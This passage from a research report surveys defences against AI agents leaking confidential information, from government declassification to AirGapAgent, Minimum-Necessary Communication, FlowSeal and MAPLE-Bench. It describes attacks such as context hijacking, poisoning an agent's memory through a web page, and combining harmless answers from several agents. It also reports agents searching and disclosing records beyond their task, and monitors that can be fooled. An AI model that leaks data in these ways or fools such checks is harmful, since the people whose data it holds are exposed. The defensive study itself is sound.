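| CIA, after finding copies online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
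| All five | 22,053 | 1,353 | 64% | 12% | 24% |

The bottom row overstates the share of improper withdrawals, because the Air Force removed most of the records but supplied only 30% of the sample. Weighting each group by its size reduces the improper share to about 12% and raises the questionable share to about 17%. FEMA's records all count as improper because the rules at the time banned reclassification, whatever the records contained.

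However, a record counted as "proper" if any part of it still met the standard. For the CIA, that part was often just the name of a CIA official on a list of people who had received a copy. The CIA also deliberately removed unclassified records to disguise which records it cared about. After finding a researcher's collection online, it withdrew 28 records that it had apparently declassified in response to an earlier request.

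The auditors warned that withdrawing a record could draw attention to it and increase the damage, and that withdrawal achieved little if someone had already published the contents. They also had trouble telling whether the original releases had been authorised, because agencies had documented their decisions poorly. The agencies then agreed to tell the public when they withdrew records and how many they withdrew.

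### Overclassification and backlogs

The audit is weak evidence about classification across the government, because the auditors examined old, previously released records. The Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006) nevertheless treated it as a snapshot of the whole government. Still, ISOO's director wrote in a message accompanying the audit (2006) that the problems reflected challenges in the classification system as a whole. Without reliable totals, nobody can say what proportion of current secrets are unnecessary.

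In August 2026, more than 1,200 appeals were waiting for the interagency panel that makes final decisions on declassification. The Information Security Oversight Office says over half were there because an agency had missed a deadline. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026) reports that two sets of 9/11 Commission records, including interviews with senior officials, were still awaiting review almost 25 years after the attacks.

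Harper blames much of the delay on referrals. The Archives generally can't declassify another agency's records, so it sends them back to that agency, which may send parts to several others. Under the order, if the Archives' declassification centre refers a record due for automatic declassification to an agency and the agency doesn't decide within a year, the agency's information in it becomes declassified. Aster could use a similar deadline when a summary contains information from finance, personnel and the lawyers, but it would be dangerous to release the list of layoffs just because one of them hadn't replied.

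Declassifying a record doesn't by itself make it available to the public. In 2006 the Archives had about 450 million pages that agencies had processed but its own staff had not.

The order encourages people with access to challenge labels they think are wrong, and forbids retaliation against them. It also sets penalties for disclosing secrets and classifying information improperly. But a leak is much easier to notice than an unnecessary secret, so officials have reason to be overcautious. Harper proposes financial penalties for senior leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, and awards for employees whose challenges succeed. A company that punishes its staff only when an agent leaks information should expect them to choose labels that are too strict.

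### Guards between networks

Governments often keep information at different classification levels on separate computer networks, but some of it has to move between them. An analyst on a secret network may need public weather reports, and a ship's crew may need a warning based on secret intelligence. A guard is a system between two networks that checks what passes from one to the other.

Moving data to a more secret network mainly threatens integrity, because a file from outside may contain malicious code. The link can be physically one-way, so that no secrets can leak back. Moving data to a less secret network threatens confidentiality. The software that does this is called a trusted downgrader, because it is allowed to break the usual ban on copying from a higher level to a lower one. It checks each message against rules that officials have approved, removes anything the lower network is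 not allowed to receive, and can refer doubtful cases to a person.

Guards can read the classification tags that marking software attaches to files, according to *Department of Defence Manual (DoDM) 5200.01*, a guide by the software company Fortra. But a guard that relied on tags alone would pass any secret with the wrong tag, so it also needs to examine the contents. This is easiest when messages have fixed fields. A downgrader can delete a sensor's name from its field in a position report, but it may miss the same information in a paragraph that describes the sensor without naming it. Agents often communicate in ordinary prose, which would make messages between Aster's finance and support agents harder for a guard to check.

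### What the practice depends on

A classified document normally identifies the person responsible for its label. Agent systems can record which agent wrote a memory, but there may be no person responsible for the memory's label. In Microsoft's AIM, for example, a model labels each memory private or public. Aster could make its finance director responsible for the finance agent's labels, although she could check only a sample of them.

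Markings also have to be visible to whoever handles the information. Labelling software can apply them more consistently than people can, including to summaries. An ordinary folder of agent notes has no markings unless someone adds them.

Governments have trouble knowing who holds a document, which is why their rules refer to "known" holders. Still, they can keep distribution lists and ask each recipient to pass on a notice. A note in shared memory has no distribution list, and other agents may already have written notes based on it. Without software that tracks those notes, Aster would not know which agents to notify about the legal memo.

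Agent systems also lack a direct equivalent of penalties. Officials who mishandle secrets, even through negligence, can face suspension without pay, dismissal or loss of access. Aster can cut off an agent's access, but this only limits further harm, so any deterrent has to apply to the people who deploy and supervise the agent. However, Aster can make the agent forget the memo by restarting it with an empty context, which no government can do with an employee, unless the agent finds a copy in memory.

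## Releasing only what the receiving agent needs

An agent that never released restricted information could not arrange a meeting. To offer Tuesday at two, it has to reveal that its user is free then, which it learned from a private calendar. Strict noninterference would forbid the offer, because a different calendar could have led to a different message. Practical systems therefore need controlled release, which means deliberately disclosing part of the restricted information under set rules. Computer scientists call this declassification, but unlike official declassification, which ends a secret altogether, it can cover a single message to one recipient.

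*Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, gives other examples. A company may publish its average salary without publishing anyone's pay, and a seller of information reveals it once the buyer has paid. Even a failed login releases a little information, since it shows that one guess at the password was wrong. In each case, someone could exploit the release to extract more than its designers intended.

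### Four questions about a release

Sabelfeld and Sands classify release rules by what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. Aster could answer these questions for the takeover as follows.

| Question | Aster's answer |
|---|---|
| What? | The deal and the price of $40 a share, but not the layoffs |
| Who? | The finance director, and no agent, supplier or customer |
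| Where? | The system that publishes press releases |
| When? | Once the announcement is out, which Aster plans for 9:00 on 16 March |

A rule can fail if it limits how much information is released but not who chooses which information. For example, if a shop may record up to four digits of a customer's card number with each purchase, an attacker who chooses the digits can ask for different ones each time and collect the whole number.

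The "what" can be exact. Noninterference requires that an outsider see the same thing, f(p, s), whatever the secret s is. A controlled release relaxes this for one permitted fact about the secret, r(s):

```
f(p, s) = f(p, s′)   whenever   r(s) = r(s′)
```

If r(s) is whether Eli is free on Tuesday at two, the agent must send the same messages whether he spends that morning at a hospital or at the gym.

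However, repeated small releases can add up to a large one. If Aster's support agent may confirm or deny guesses at the takeover price, a customer who keeps guessing will eventually learn that it is $40. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that testing whether two values are equal can in principle reveal a whole secret, though more slowly than stating it.

The release can depend on an event instead of a time, as when a seller releases a software key after confirming payment. This is also safer for Aster, because if the lawyers postpone the announcement by an hour, an agent that relies on the clock will still reveal the deal at 9:00.

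### Releases an attacker cannot influence

*Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced the requirement that an attacker who can partly control a system must not be able to affect what it releases or whether it releases anything. An attacker who interferes with the system then learns no more than one who only watches it.

Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate this with a short program:

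```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

Here z is secret, y is public, and x is a switch that controls whether the release happens. The release is robust only if an attacker can neither change x nor change what is released by copying a different secret into z.

Suppose Aster's support agent is allowed to discuss the deal once shared memory contains the note "announced". The procurement agent can also write to that memory, so a hostile web page could cause the procurement agent to save that note on 10 March. Aster could prevent this by accepting the note only from the system that publishes press releases.

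Robustness makes a system easier to check, because its designers need to consider only what it releases when nobody attacks it. They still have to judge whether that release is acceptable, since a program that published the list of layoffs every morning would also be robust.

The requirement is also too strict for many useful systems. When a supplier asks how many motors Aster needs in June, the question has to influence the answer. Myers and colleagues therefore allow "endorsement", an explicit step that treats untrusted input as trusted. Aster could endorse a supplier's question after checking that it concerns a part the supplier already sells to Aster.

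### Choosing the data before the conversation

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to language models. It describes an attack called context hijacking, which misrepresents the situation so that an agent treats sharing information as proper. In one example, an agent is booking a restaurant table when the other party claims that aliens are invading and that revealing the user's age will save the Earth.

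AirGapAgent uses two models. Before the conversation starts, a "minimizer" reads the user's request and data, and selects the data the task needs. The second model talks to the outside party and receives only that data. The outside party can still fool the second model, but can't get anything the minimizer left out, and nothing the outside party writes reaches the minimizer.

A single hijacking message cut the share of private data protected by an ordinary Gemini Ultra agent from 94% to 45%. AirGapAgent protected 97% under the same attack. If the other party has a good reason to request more data, such as a doctor who needs to know about a patient's habits, AirGapAgent asks the user.

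These tests used tidy profiles with 26 fields, such as age and allergies. Deciding which parts of a mailbox a request needs is harder, and *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this as an open problem. *Minim* (2026) handles one messy kind of data, the contents of a user's screen. For example, if a user wants help answering an email while a notification shows a login code, a program on the user's computer replaces the code with a placeholder before a remote agent sees the screen.

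Giving an agent less data doesn't help much if it can fetch the rest itself. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave web agents a short summary for each task, such as returning a purchase, but left fuller records accessible. The website then asked for something missing from the summary and encouraged the agent to fill in optional fields. Many agents searched for the missing item, read other private records in the process, and entered some of what they found. Across three agent frameworks, the average rate of unauthorised disclosure was about 37%, counting only completed tasks. Some of the disclosed information was about other people, such as relatives and travelling companions. AirGapAgent's second model could not have searched the full records because it has no access to them.

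### Minimum-Necessary Communication

Agents that work together need a decision about each message as well as each task. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proposes Minimum-Necessary Communication, a protocol that chooses the message and controls what happens to it afterwards.

Suppose the takeover will use most of Aster's cash in March, so the procurement agent must limit its orders. The finance agent has to tell it about the limit without revealing the deal. The protocol starts with a contract, which comes from the application or whoever sets its policy, never from the receiving agent.

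| Part of the contract | Example at Aster |
|---|---|
| Purpose (p) | Planning the March orders |
| Recipient (r) | The procurement agent |
| Allowed fields (F) | Spending limit |
| Lifetime (ℓ) | Until 9:00 on 16 March |
| Permitted onward recipients, including logs (φ) | None |
| Permission to save to memory (μ) | No |

The application then generates a fixed set of candidate messages. A validator removes any that break the contract or lack information the recipient needs to do its job, and the protocol picks the least risky of those left.

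| Candidate | Result |
|---|---|
| "We are buying Birch, so keep March orders under $2 million." | Rejected, because the reason is not an allowed field |
| "Spend carefully in March." | Rejected, because it gives no limit |
| A separate limit for each week of March | Sufficient, but a sudden drop shows when the money will leave |
| "Keep March orders under $2 million." | Chosen |

In symbols, the chosen message d* is:

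```
d* = arg min R(d; H, Z)   over all d in D
     subject to   valid(d) = 1   and   need(d, p, r) = 1
```

D is the set of candidates, and "valid" and "need" stand for the validator's two checks. R estimates the risk of sending d, given the public context Z and, in one version of the protocol, the earlier messages H. R can be a set of cautious rules or a trained model.

A reference monitor checks the recipient, purpose, fields, channel and expiry time before the message goes out. It checks again when an agent tries to forward the message, save it or read it from memory. Anything an agent derives from the message gets a contract of its own, marked here with a prime, which may be narrower than the original but never wider:

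```
F′ ⊆ F,   φ′ ⊆ φ,   ℓ′ ≤ ℓ,   μ′ ≤ μ
```

If the procurement agent turned the spending limit into a weekly plan, the plan would also expire on 16 March, and the agent could not forward it.

The lifetime ends a permission on a certain date, whereas Aster's announcement ends a restriction. Because a contract can never widen, nobody can convert an old confidential message about the price into a public one on 16 March. Aster would have to issue a new message under a new contract.

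### A budget for repeated disclosures

Several messages can together reveal something that none of them reveals alone, so one version of the protocol keeps a running total. Each message costs the amount by which it raises the estimated risk r̂ of everything disclosed so far:

```
cost of d = max{ 0, r̂(H with d added, Z) − r̂(H, Z) }
```

The protocol rejects a message that would use more than a set amount of a budget B or take the total over B. In tests with five budgets, raising B from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the share of completed tasks from 42.1% to 56.7%. It also increased the leak, measured as an attacker's extra accuracy, from 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points. Doubling B to 2.0 increased the leak to 6.2 points without helping the agents complete more tasks.

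The total is only as accurate as the risk estimate. If the estimator doesn't account for a spending limit and a cancelled holiday both pointing to a takeover, it will assign too little risk to the second message.

### How well the protocol worked

Xu and colleagues ran 200 scenarios on each of three small models, including Llama-3-8B. To measure leaks, they had five kinds of attacker guess a private fact, first from the agents' public result alone and then with the agents' internal messages too. The table shows how much the internal messages improved the most successful attacker's accuracy. The last column comes from a separate test in which every method sent the same text, and agents then tried to forward, log or save it, or to read it after it had expired.

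| Method | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain, in percentage points | Forbidden later uses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents share everything | 37.3% | 32.6 | 97.6% |
| Reference monitor alone | 40.2% | 24.6 | 0.8% |
| Rewriting the text alone | 32.5% | 6.3 | 99.9% |
| Fixed short messages | 52.8% | 3.5 | 95.4% |
| Minimum-Necessary Communication | 56.7% | 3.5 | 0.4% |
| The same, with a budget | 47.3% | 2.6 | 0.4% |
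| The same, with a budget and a trusted broker | 37.8% | 1.7 | 0.3% |

Fixed short messages protected the private fact as well as the full protocol did, so most of that protection comes from limiting what agents can write. The 99.9% in the last column is unsurprising, because a method that only rewrites text cannot stop anyone from forwarding it. The reference monitor is a fairer comparison. It blocked nearly as many forbidden uses as the full protocol, but it let far more private information into the original messages. The full protocol both keeps private information out of messages and blocks forbidden uses.

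The agents also completed more tasks when they shared less, which differs from the usual trade-off between privacy and usefulness. This may be because small models handle short messages better, so larger models might not show the same gain.

### When the pattern reveals the reason

Removing sensitive words from a message may not hide the secret. If Eli's agent deletes "cancer treatment" but reports that he is unavailable every third Tuesday until June, a colleague may guess the reason from the schedule. In a test by Xu and colleagues, models that read unprotected messages between agents guessed private facts 33 to 67 percentage points more accurately than when they saw only the public result. Redaction reduced this gain, and the protocol's short messages eliminated it. For Eli, a short message would offer one time when he is free.

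An agent can also prove that a condition holds without sending the underlying data. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that exchange such proofs, for example to show that a number is within a permitted range. Aster's finance agent could prove that the budget covers an order without revealing the balance. The receiving agent wouldn't have to trust the finance agent's calculation, but the proof can't show that the balance used was correct.

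### Asking a second model to approve

Another approach is to let the agent write without restrictions and have a separate model approve each release. Cheong and colleagues tested this on web forms. Just before the agent submitted a form, a second model compared it with the user's summary and emptied any optional field whose contents did not come from that summary. Unauthorised disclosure about the user fell from 32.4% to 1.2%, and disclosure about other people from 43.9% to 1.4%. The agents completed as many tasks as before, whereas giving them strict instructions had reduced task completion.

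This filter always lets required fields through, and it uses the website's own form to identify them. A dishonest website could mark every field as required, so the release would not be robust in the sense used by Myers and colleagues. The test did not cover this weakness.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a system for agents that face an attacker. Code outside the agent intercepts everything the agent tries to write or share. If the recipient is unknown and the agent has read protected records, a separate model receives only those records and the proposed text, and returns "safe" or "blocked". This model isn't given the conversation in which the attacker made the request sound reasonable.

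The researchers compared FlowSeal with an agent instructed to verify identities and obtain consent before sharing. They used three attacks that don't look like requests for information.

| Attack | Items leaked with instructions | Items leaked with FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent to fill in its part of a shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Ask it to delete the false entries from a list, so that the true ones remain | 75.6% | 2.3% |
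| Ask for a harmless reply by email, but for the details in a shared document | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 44.7% for the agent with instructions. It needed the approving model to limit leaks while still completing tasks. When the researchers replaced that model with a rule that approved everything, 24.9% of items leaked in the shared-document attack. A rule that blocked everything sent to unknown recipients cut this to 1.3%, but the agents then completed no ordinary tasks.

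Shim and colleagues report that the approving model sometimes misses paraphrased secrets and sometimes blocks a message that only mentions a record's name. Their proof that no secret reaches an unauthorised recipient explicitly excludes the model's errors. They also did not test prompt injection. An attacker who could influence the proposed text might use it to give the approving model instructions.

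A model that approves disclosures is easier to fool when it accepts the attacker's description of the task. In a live test with Gmail and the document service Notion, PrivacyChecker approved disclosures because the attacker's page described them as coordinating a patient's treatment, and 34.7% of items leaked. The agent could also ignore PrivacyChecker's verdict. FlowSeal leaked nothing in the same test.

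Companies already use models to check agents' actions. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google Cloud's agent platform checks each proposed tool call against the user's intent and plain-language rules before the call runs. AirGapAgent's lead author and a collaborator designed this check.

### Human approval, one message at a time

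People can also approve releases, but approval is only useful if the agent sends what the person saw. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that ties each approval to the exact content, the recipient, the versions of the source documents, their labels and a deadline. If the agent changes a word or chooses another recipient, the approval no longer applies.

Each approval also works only once. If a crash leaves it unclear whether the message went out, the system treats the approval as used and doesn't resend the message automatically. The source keeps its label, so approving one message about the Birch price would leave the price just as restricted for the next one.

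Zhang reports no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals in 33 scripted safety tasks. Those tasks tested the whole system and did not measure whether people approve the right messages. Zhang's system can't stop a trusted recipient from forwarding what it receives. Minimum-Necessary Communication can prevent this forwarding if the recipient's messages and memory pass through its monitor.

Exact approvals give people more to read, and Aster's finance director might approve a long queue of messages with little scrutiny, as Claude Code's users tend to do with permission requests. She would also have to notice when a set of weekly spending limits reveals the date of a payment. It would be better for her to review unusual releases and let contracts cover routine ones.

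An agent must also recognise when to ask for consent. In another test of FlowSeal, the data owner would consent to a legitimate request if asked. FlowSeal's agents disclosed 32.7% of the items they should have shared, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the other defences, mainly because they asked for consent less often.

### Tasks with no safe message

Sometimes any useful message reveals the secret. Suppose that on 10 March the procurement agent is about to sign a five-year contract with Birch's main competitor. The finance agent needs to stop the contract, but objecting to that particular one would suggest that Aster has plans for Birch.

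In such cases, Xu and colleagues' protocol can pass the private part of the work to a trusted broker that returns only a result, send nothing, or ask the user. They tested 400 cases in which the recipient needed evidence drawn from private information. In many of those cases, no short message was safe to send.

| Method | Tasks completed | Cases that exposed forbidden information |
|---|---|---|
| Agents share everything | 86.5% | 58.4% |
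| Rewriting the text alone | 74.5% | 19.4% |
| Minimum-Necessary Communication | 68.4% | 4.2% |
| The same, with a budget and a trusted broker | 80.4% | 1.6% |

The broker handled 41.6% of the cases and recovered much of the lost usefulness, but in the main test, adding it made agents complete fewer tasks. The coordinating agent often received a correct result but failed to work it into its plan.

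A broker would not fully solve Aster's problem either, because "contract refused" is itself a hint. Aster could hide the reason by sending every supplier's long contracts for review in March. This would delay some harmless contracts, and it would work best if Aster had held similar reviews before.

### Who writes the candidate messages?

The protocol selects the least risky sufficient message, but only from the candidates that an application's developers have allowed for. If they allow for weekly spending limits but not a monthly one, the protocol will select the weekly limits and label them the minimum necessary, even if a monthly limit would be sufficient and less risky. Developers also supply the validator, so if they misjudge what the recipient needs, it can block a useful message or approve an excessive one.

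In 50 live scenarios, agents that worded the permitted information themselves leaked nothing that the test detected, but their formatting and copying errors meant that only 64% of the messages were usable. When software assembled the messages from the permitted fields, all 50 were usable. Fixed fields suit a spending limit or a meeting time better than an unexpected warning about a faulty motor.

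*ToolMinimize* (2026) similarly relies on developers. It rewrites an agent's requests to outside tools just before they run, and is most accurate when each tool's description marks the minimum information the tool needs. Without those marks, it goes by which fields the tool lists as required or optional. For example, if a supplier's unmarked ordering tool required a reason for every order, ToolMinimize would treat the reason as necessary, even if the supplier could fill the order without it.

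## Disclosures that are harmless alone and harmful together

A filter that checks messages one at a time can assess each one correctly and still miss two kinds of failure. In accumulation, a recipient infers a prohibited fact by combining several facts it is allowed to have. In onward passage, a permitted recipient passes a fact to another recipient that is not allowed to have it.

Suppose Aster's support agent learns three things in early March:

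- The finance agent says that refunds above $5,000 must wait until April, because Aster is saving cash for a large payment.
- The procurement agent says that it has paused price talks with Birch, which makes a part for some of Aster's machines, so nobody can quote next year's prices for them.
- The staff calendar shows that every support employee must be at work at 9:00 on 16 March.

The support agent needs each fact to answer customers or plan shifts. But a company that is saving cash, has stopped bargaining with Birch and expects a surge in calls on a particular morning is probably about to buy Birch. The agent could infer the takeover and its date without seeing a deal document.

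As an example of onward passage, suppose the finance agent properly tells the procurement agent to keep March orders under $2 million. A customer then asks the support agent why a machine is late. The support agent asks the procurement agent, which mentions the limit, and the customer learns that Aster is short of cash. A check on the finance agent's message would have correctly approved it.

### Questions spread over several agents

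Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested what an attacker can infer by questioning several agents in turn and combining their answers. Each agent holds one table of facts that are harmless on their own. For example, one table links customer numbers to names, another links customer numbers to purchases, and a third holds insurance claims. An attacker who joins the tables can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought equipment to monitor his heart.

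The researchers wrote 119 scenarios with both harmful and harmless combinations, so that an agent could not score well by refusing everything. They gave the attacker a correct plan of which agents to ask and in what order, which makes the results closer to a worst case. The attacker always ran on Qwen3-32B. Each cell in the table below gives the share of harmful combinations that the agents completely blocked, then the share of harmless ones that they allowed.

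| What the defending agents did | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned about their own data | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Also had a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8% / 76.4% | 33.7% / 67.3% | 75.9% / 64.4% |
| Also saw the earlier questions put to them | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Also estimated what the asker knew and wanted | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
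| Voted several times alone, with one vote enough to block | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Voted together on a shared history, with one vote enough to block | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

Qwen and Gemini averaged 50% across the two measures when they reasoned only about their own data, the same score an agent would get by refusing every question. Showing an agent its own earlier questions helped GPT-5 a great deal but did not help Qwen.

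Patil and colleagues favour the shared history, which gave Gemini the study's best average, 79.8%. But a Qwen agent voting alone did about as well on average as the group (78.7% against 78.4%). Sharing the history mainly let Qwen and Gemini agents answer more harmless questions, probably because they could see what the asker had already received. Aster could pool its own agents' histories in this way, but it could not see what a supplier had learned from Birch's agents.

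### Secrets an agent was never told

Harmless disclosures can add up to a harmful one without an attacker. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent preparing an expense report for its user's manager. The agent reads a restaurant charge, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card that identifies the guest as a competitor's recruiter, and a search for "non-compete validity". Its report suggests that the user is looking for another job.

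Qiao and colleagues' benchmark has 1,000 cases in which no single tool result supports a sensitive conclusion, but some combination of two or more does. Six models, including GPT-5.4, completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the conclusion in 88.6% of cases. This rate doesn't show how often ordinary work leads to such disclosures, because every result that the task required also contained a piece of the secret. The researchers compare the problem to the "mosaic effect" in intelligence work, which is also why US officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts.

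Memory makes the pieces harder to notice because they can arrive weeks apart. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. A public directory in a later session lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. When the user asks for a packing list, the agent may mention the counselling. Nobody could have labelled the date as sensitive when the agent saved it, because the directory entry that made it sensitive came later.

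The MemJoin benchmark has 288 invented cases. In each one, the full history reveals a link between a person, a sensitive service, a place and a date, but no single session does. Six memory systems, including Mem0, saved each history in order and later retrieved up to five entries for an ordinary task that did not require that link. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, then wrote every answer and was instructed not to volunteer private facts. A case counted as disclosed only if at least two of three answers stated the whole link.

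The memory systems disclosed between 5.9% and 13.9% of the secrets, compared with 22.9% when the model read the full history. Some of the difference came from the systems losing information. LangMem, which disclosed the least, gave the model all the necessary facts only 60.2% of the time. Memory could also cause disclosures that the full history did not. Of the 40 secrets disclosed with A-Mem, 15 stayed hidden when the model read the original conversations.

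Disclosure depended on the connections between facts as well as the facts themselves. Yang and colleagues replaced names and identifiers that linked one entry to another. In 207 cases where the service, place and date all remained visible, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another system, MemGPT. They also compared this remedy with four others across nearly all the cases. Each cell gives the share of secrets disclosed, then the share of tasks completed.

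| Remedy | A-Mem | MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% / 20.1% | 11.1% / 18.1% |
| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.2% / 20.2% | 5.9% / 20.9% |
| Mask personal details | 0.0% / 5.2% | 0.0% / 7.0% |
| Remove links between entries | 5.6% / 19.2% | 1.4% / 20.6% |
| Retrieve only one entry | 0.0% / 13.2% | 0.0% / 16.0% |
| Have a second model filter the answer | 0.0% / 27.8% | 0.3% / 28.1% |

The filter's results look best, but it was given what each task permitted, which a company would have to specify. Its gain in completed tasks also came mostly from tasks that required the answer to leave out unrelated personal details. Removing links barely changed the completion rate, but answers became less helpful on tasks that needed the remembered content, and refusals nearly doubled. Aster's agents would have the same problem, because a support agent has to tell which notes concern the same supplier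 to answer questions about that supplier.

### Judging the whole path

Neither benchmark tests what a recipient passes on. *Judging Before Propagation* (Wu et al., October 2026) proposes Task-Graph Contextual Integrity, which checks for accumulation and onward sharing together. It starts from a graph of the planned work. Each node is an agent with a subtask, and each arrow is a planned handover with a rule about what may be shared and why. Two agents have no arrow between them if the task gives them no reason to message each other, even if they are able to.

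The software also keeps a disclosure history for every agent. Before it releases an item from memory, it traces the path along which the item could travel and judges each step by the five parameters of contextual integrity, taking into account what the recipient at that step already knows. The release is acceptable only if every step is:

```
TGCI(d, a, P) = ⋀ CI( d, u, v, a, ρ(e) | Dₜ(v) )
                over every step e = (u, v) in P
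```

Here d is the data subject, a is the type of information, and P is the path, which may branch. At each step, u is the sender, v is the recipient, and ρ(e) is the transmission principle, which combines the rule on the arrow with the recipient's subtask. Dₜ(v) is what v has received by time t. CI is 1 if the step is acceptable and 0 if it isn't, and the large ⋀ means that CI must be 1 at every step.

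The history lets the software account for what the support agent has already received. If the agent has only the refund rule, the software can also disclose the paused price talks. Once the agent has both, the software should withhold the staff calendar. Which fact is withheld depends on the order in which they arrive, so the agent might receive two facts it could do without and miss the one it needs most.

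The software counts an item as known to an agent once it authorises the item to reach that agent, even before anyone sends it. This can block more disclosures than necessary, but it stops two separate approvals from completing a forbidden combination.

### A three-agent chain

Suppose Aster wants to tell customers when their machines will arrive. The finance agent reads the March spending limit from memory, the procurement agent decides which parts to order, and the support agent writes to customers. The first two agents are allowed to know the limit, but the support agent is not. The formula gives 1 ∧ 1 ∧ 0 = 0, so the agents may not pass the limit along the whole chain.

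Wu and colleagues offer two ways to enforce this verdict. Full-Scope mode blocks the item at the start if any later step is unacceptable. Auto-Region mode lets the item pass through the acceptable steps, then removes it from messages that would take it further.

| Step | Acceptable? | Full-Scope | Auto-Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory to finance agent | Yes | Blocks the limit | Releases the limit |
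| Finance agent to procurement agent | Yes | Nothing to pass on | Lets the limit through |
| Procurement agent to support agent | No | Nothing to pass on | Removes the limit from the message |

Under Full-Scope, the presence of an agent two steps later means the procurement agent must plan its orders without knowing how much it can spend. Under Auto-Region, the procurement agent can plan with that information and send the support agent only the delivery dates.

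Auto-Region relies on a gate to detect the limit in the procurement agent's message. The gate searches for the exact figure, then uses two small language models to find sentences that state or imply it. It deletes those sentences, or blocks the message if it can't separate them safely. A remark such as "we can afford only forty motors this month" might still get through. With Full-Scope, the procurement agent would not have the limit, so it could not hint at it.

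A delivery date is also partly derived from the spending limit. Under the theory, a vaguer version of an item may go wherever the item itself may go, but anything that combines the item with other information needs a new judgement. The software therefore has to detect that delivery dates combine the limit with suppliers' stock levels.

### What MAPLE-Bench measured

Wu and colleagues tested both modes on MAPLE-Bench, a set of 144 cases from health care, finance, personnel work and everyday life. Each case has four agents arranged in a chain, a tree or a branching graph, and one or two of the agents work for an attacker. Memory holds 30 items, and only seven of them help answer the task's five multiple-choice questions. Every case contains two pairs of facts that must not reach the same recipient.

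The agents in the main test ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the flows. The table gives averages per run.

| Protection | Unauthorised disclosures | Forbidden items that the attacker's agents saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.84 | 2.90 | 81.0% |
| Check each release from memory against the recipient's history | 10.47 | 1.58 | 83.3% |
| Check every transfer as it happens | 6.11 | 0.99 | 80.7% |
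| Auto-Region | 1.49 | 0.35 | 80.0% |
| Full-Scope | 0.62 | 0.16 | 77.9% |

Auto-Region reduced unauthorised disclosures by 85.8% and Full-Scope by 94.1%, compared with the check that used only the recipient's own history. Accuracy fell by 3.3 percentage points with Auto-Region and 5.3 with Full-Scope, so the agents kept 96.1% and 93.6% of their original score.

Checking every transfer left surprisingly many disclosures, given that it should also catch a forbidden handover when it happens. This may be partly because the check has to detect a secret in whatever an agent has written, whereas the new method first evaluates the original item in memory.

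The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the judge, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 68.4% with Auto-Region and 62.2% with Full-Scope. In the main test, the judge processed over 130,000 tokens per run. Full-Scope used slightly more tokens than Auto-Region because agents that lacked information kept querying memory for it.

A company using the method would have to either write a rule for each combination it wanted to prevent or trust the judge to spot combinations that nobody had listed.

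### A budget for what others can infer

A yes-or-no verdict treats a faint hint and a strong one alike. Xie and Li (2026), in *OCELOT*, instead measure how much each release would improve an observer's best guess at a secret, and limit the total for a task. Minimum-Necessary Communication has a similar budget, but OCELOT measures its budget in bits:

```
leak = log₂ ( chance that the best guess is right, after the release
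              ÷ the same chance before it )
```

Suppose a customer knows that Aster will buy one of 16 companies and considers each equally likely. If learning that the price talks are paused raises the customer's estimate of the chance that Aster will buy Birch from 1/16 to 1/4, that fact leaks two bits. If the other two facts then make the customer certain of it, the three facts together leak four bits.

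OCELOT estimates this leakage in advance by having language models guess secrets from released text. Before an agent sends something, a local model marks the sensitive parts and proposes whether to send each one unchanged, make it vaguer, replace it with a standard phrase, black it out or drop it. Ordinary code then checks the proposal, looks up the leakage estimates and adds them to a tamper-evident record. If the model misses a part that the rules require it to label, the code assumes the worst and normally removes that part. The code also doubles the estimate for recipients that might misuse the data and quadruples it for hostile ones.

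In an example with made-up figures, an agent buying a plane ticket has a disclosure budget of four bits. The search for flights uses none of it, because the broker doesn't need to know who is travelling. The airline needs the passenger's name (1.2 bits) and date of birth (1.4 bits), which brings the total to 2.6 bits. The card details may go only to the payment company.

On 500 synthetic tasks, OCELOT leaked 0.31 bits on average and completed 91.3% of the tasks. PrivacyChecker, which judges each release separately, leaked 1.97 bits and completed 86.1%, while CaMeL leaked 0.52 bits and completed 62.3%. In tasks of up to 50 steps, cumulative leakage passed four bits between steps 18 and 24 for most systems that don't keep a running total, while OCELOT's levelled off at about one bit. On 200 tasks that people wrote and labelled, OCELOT leaked 0.61 bits.

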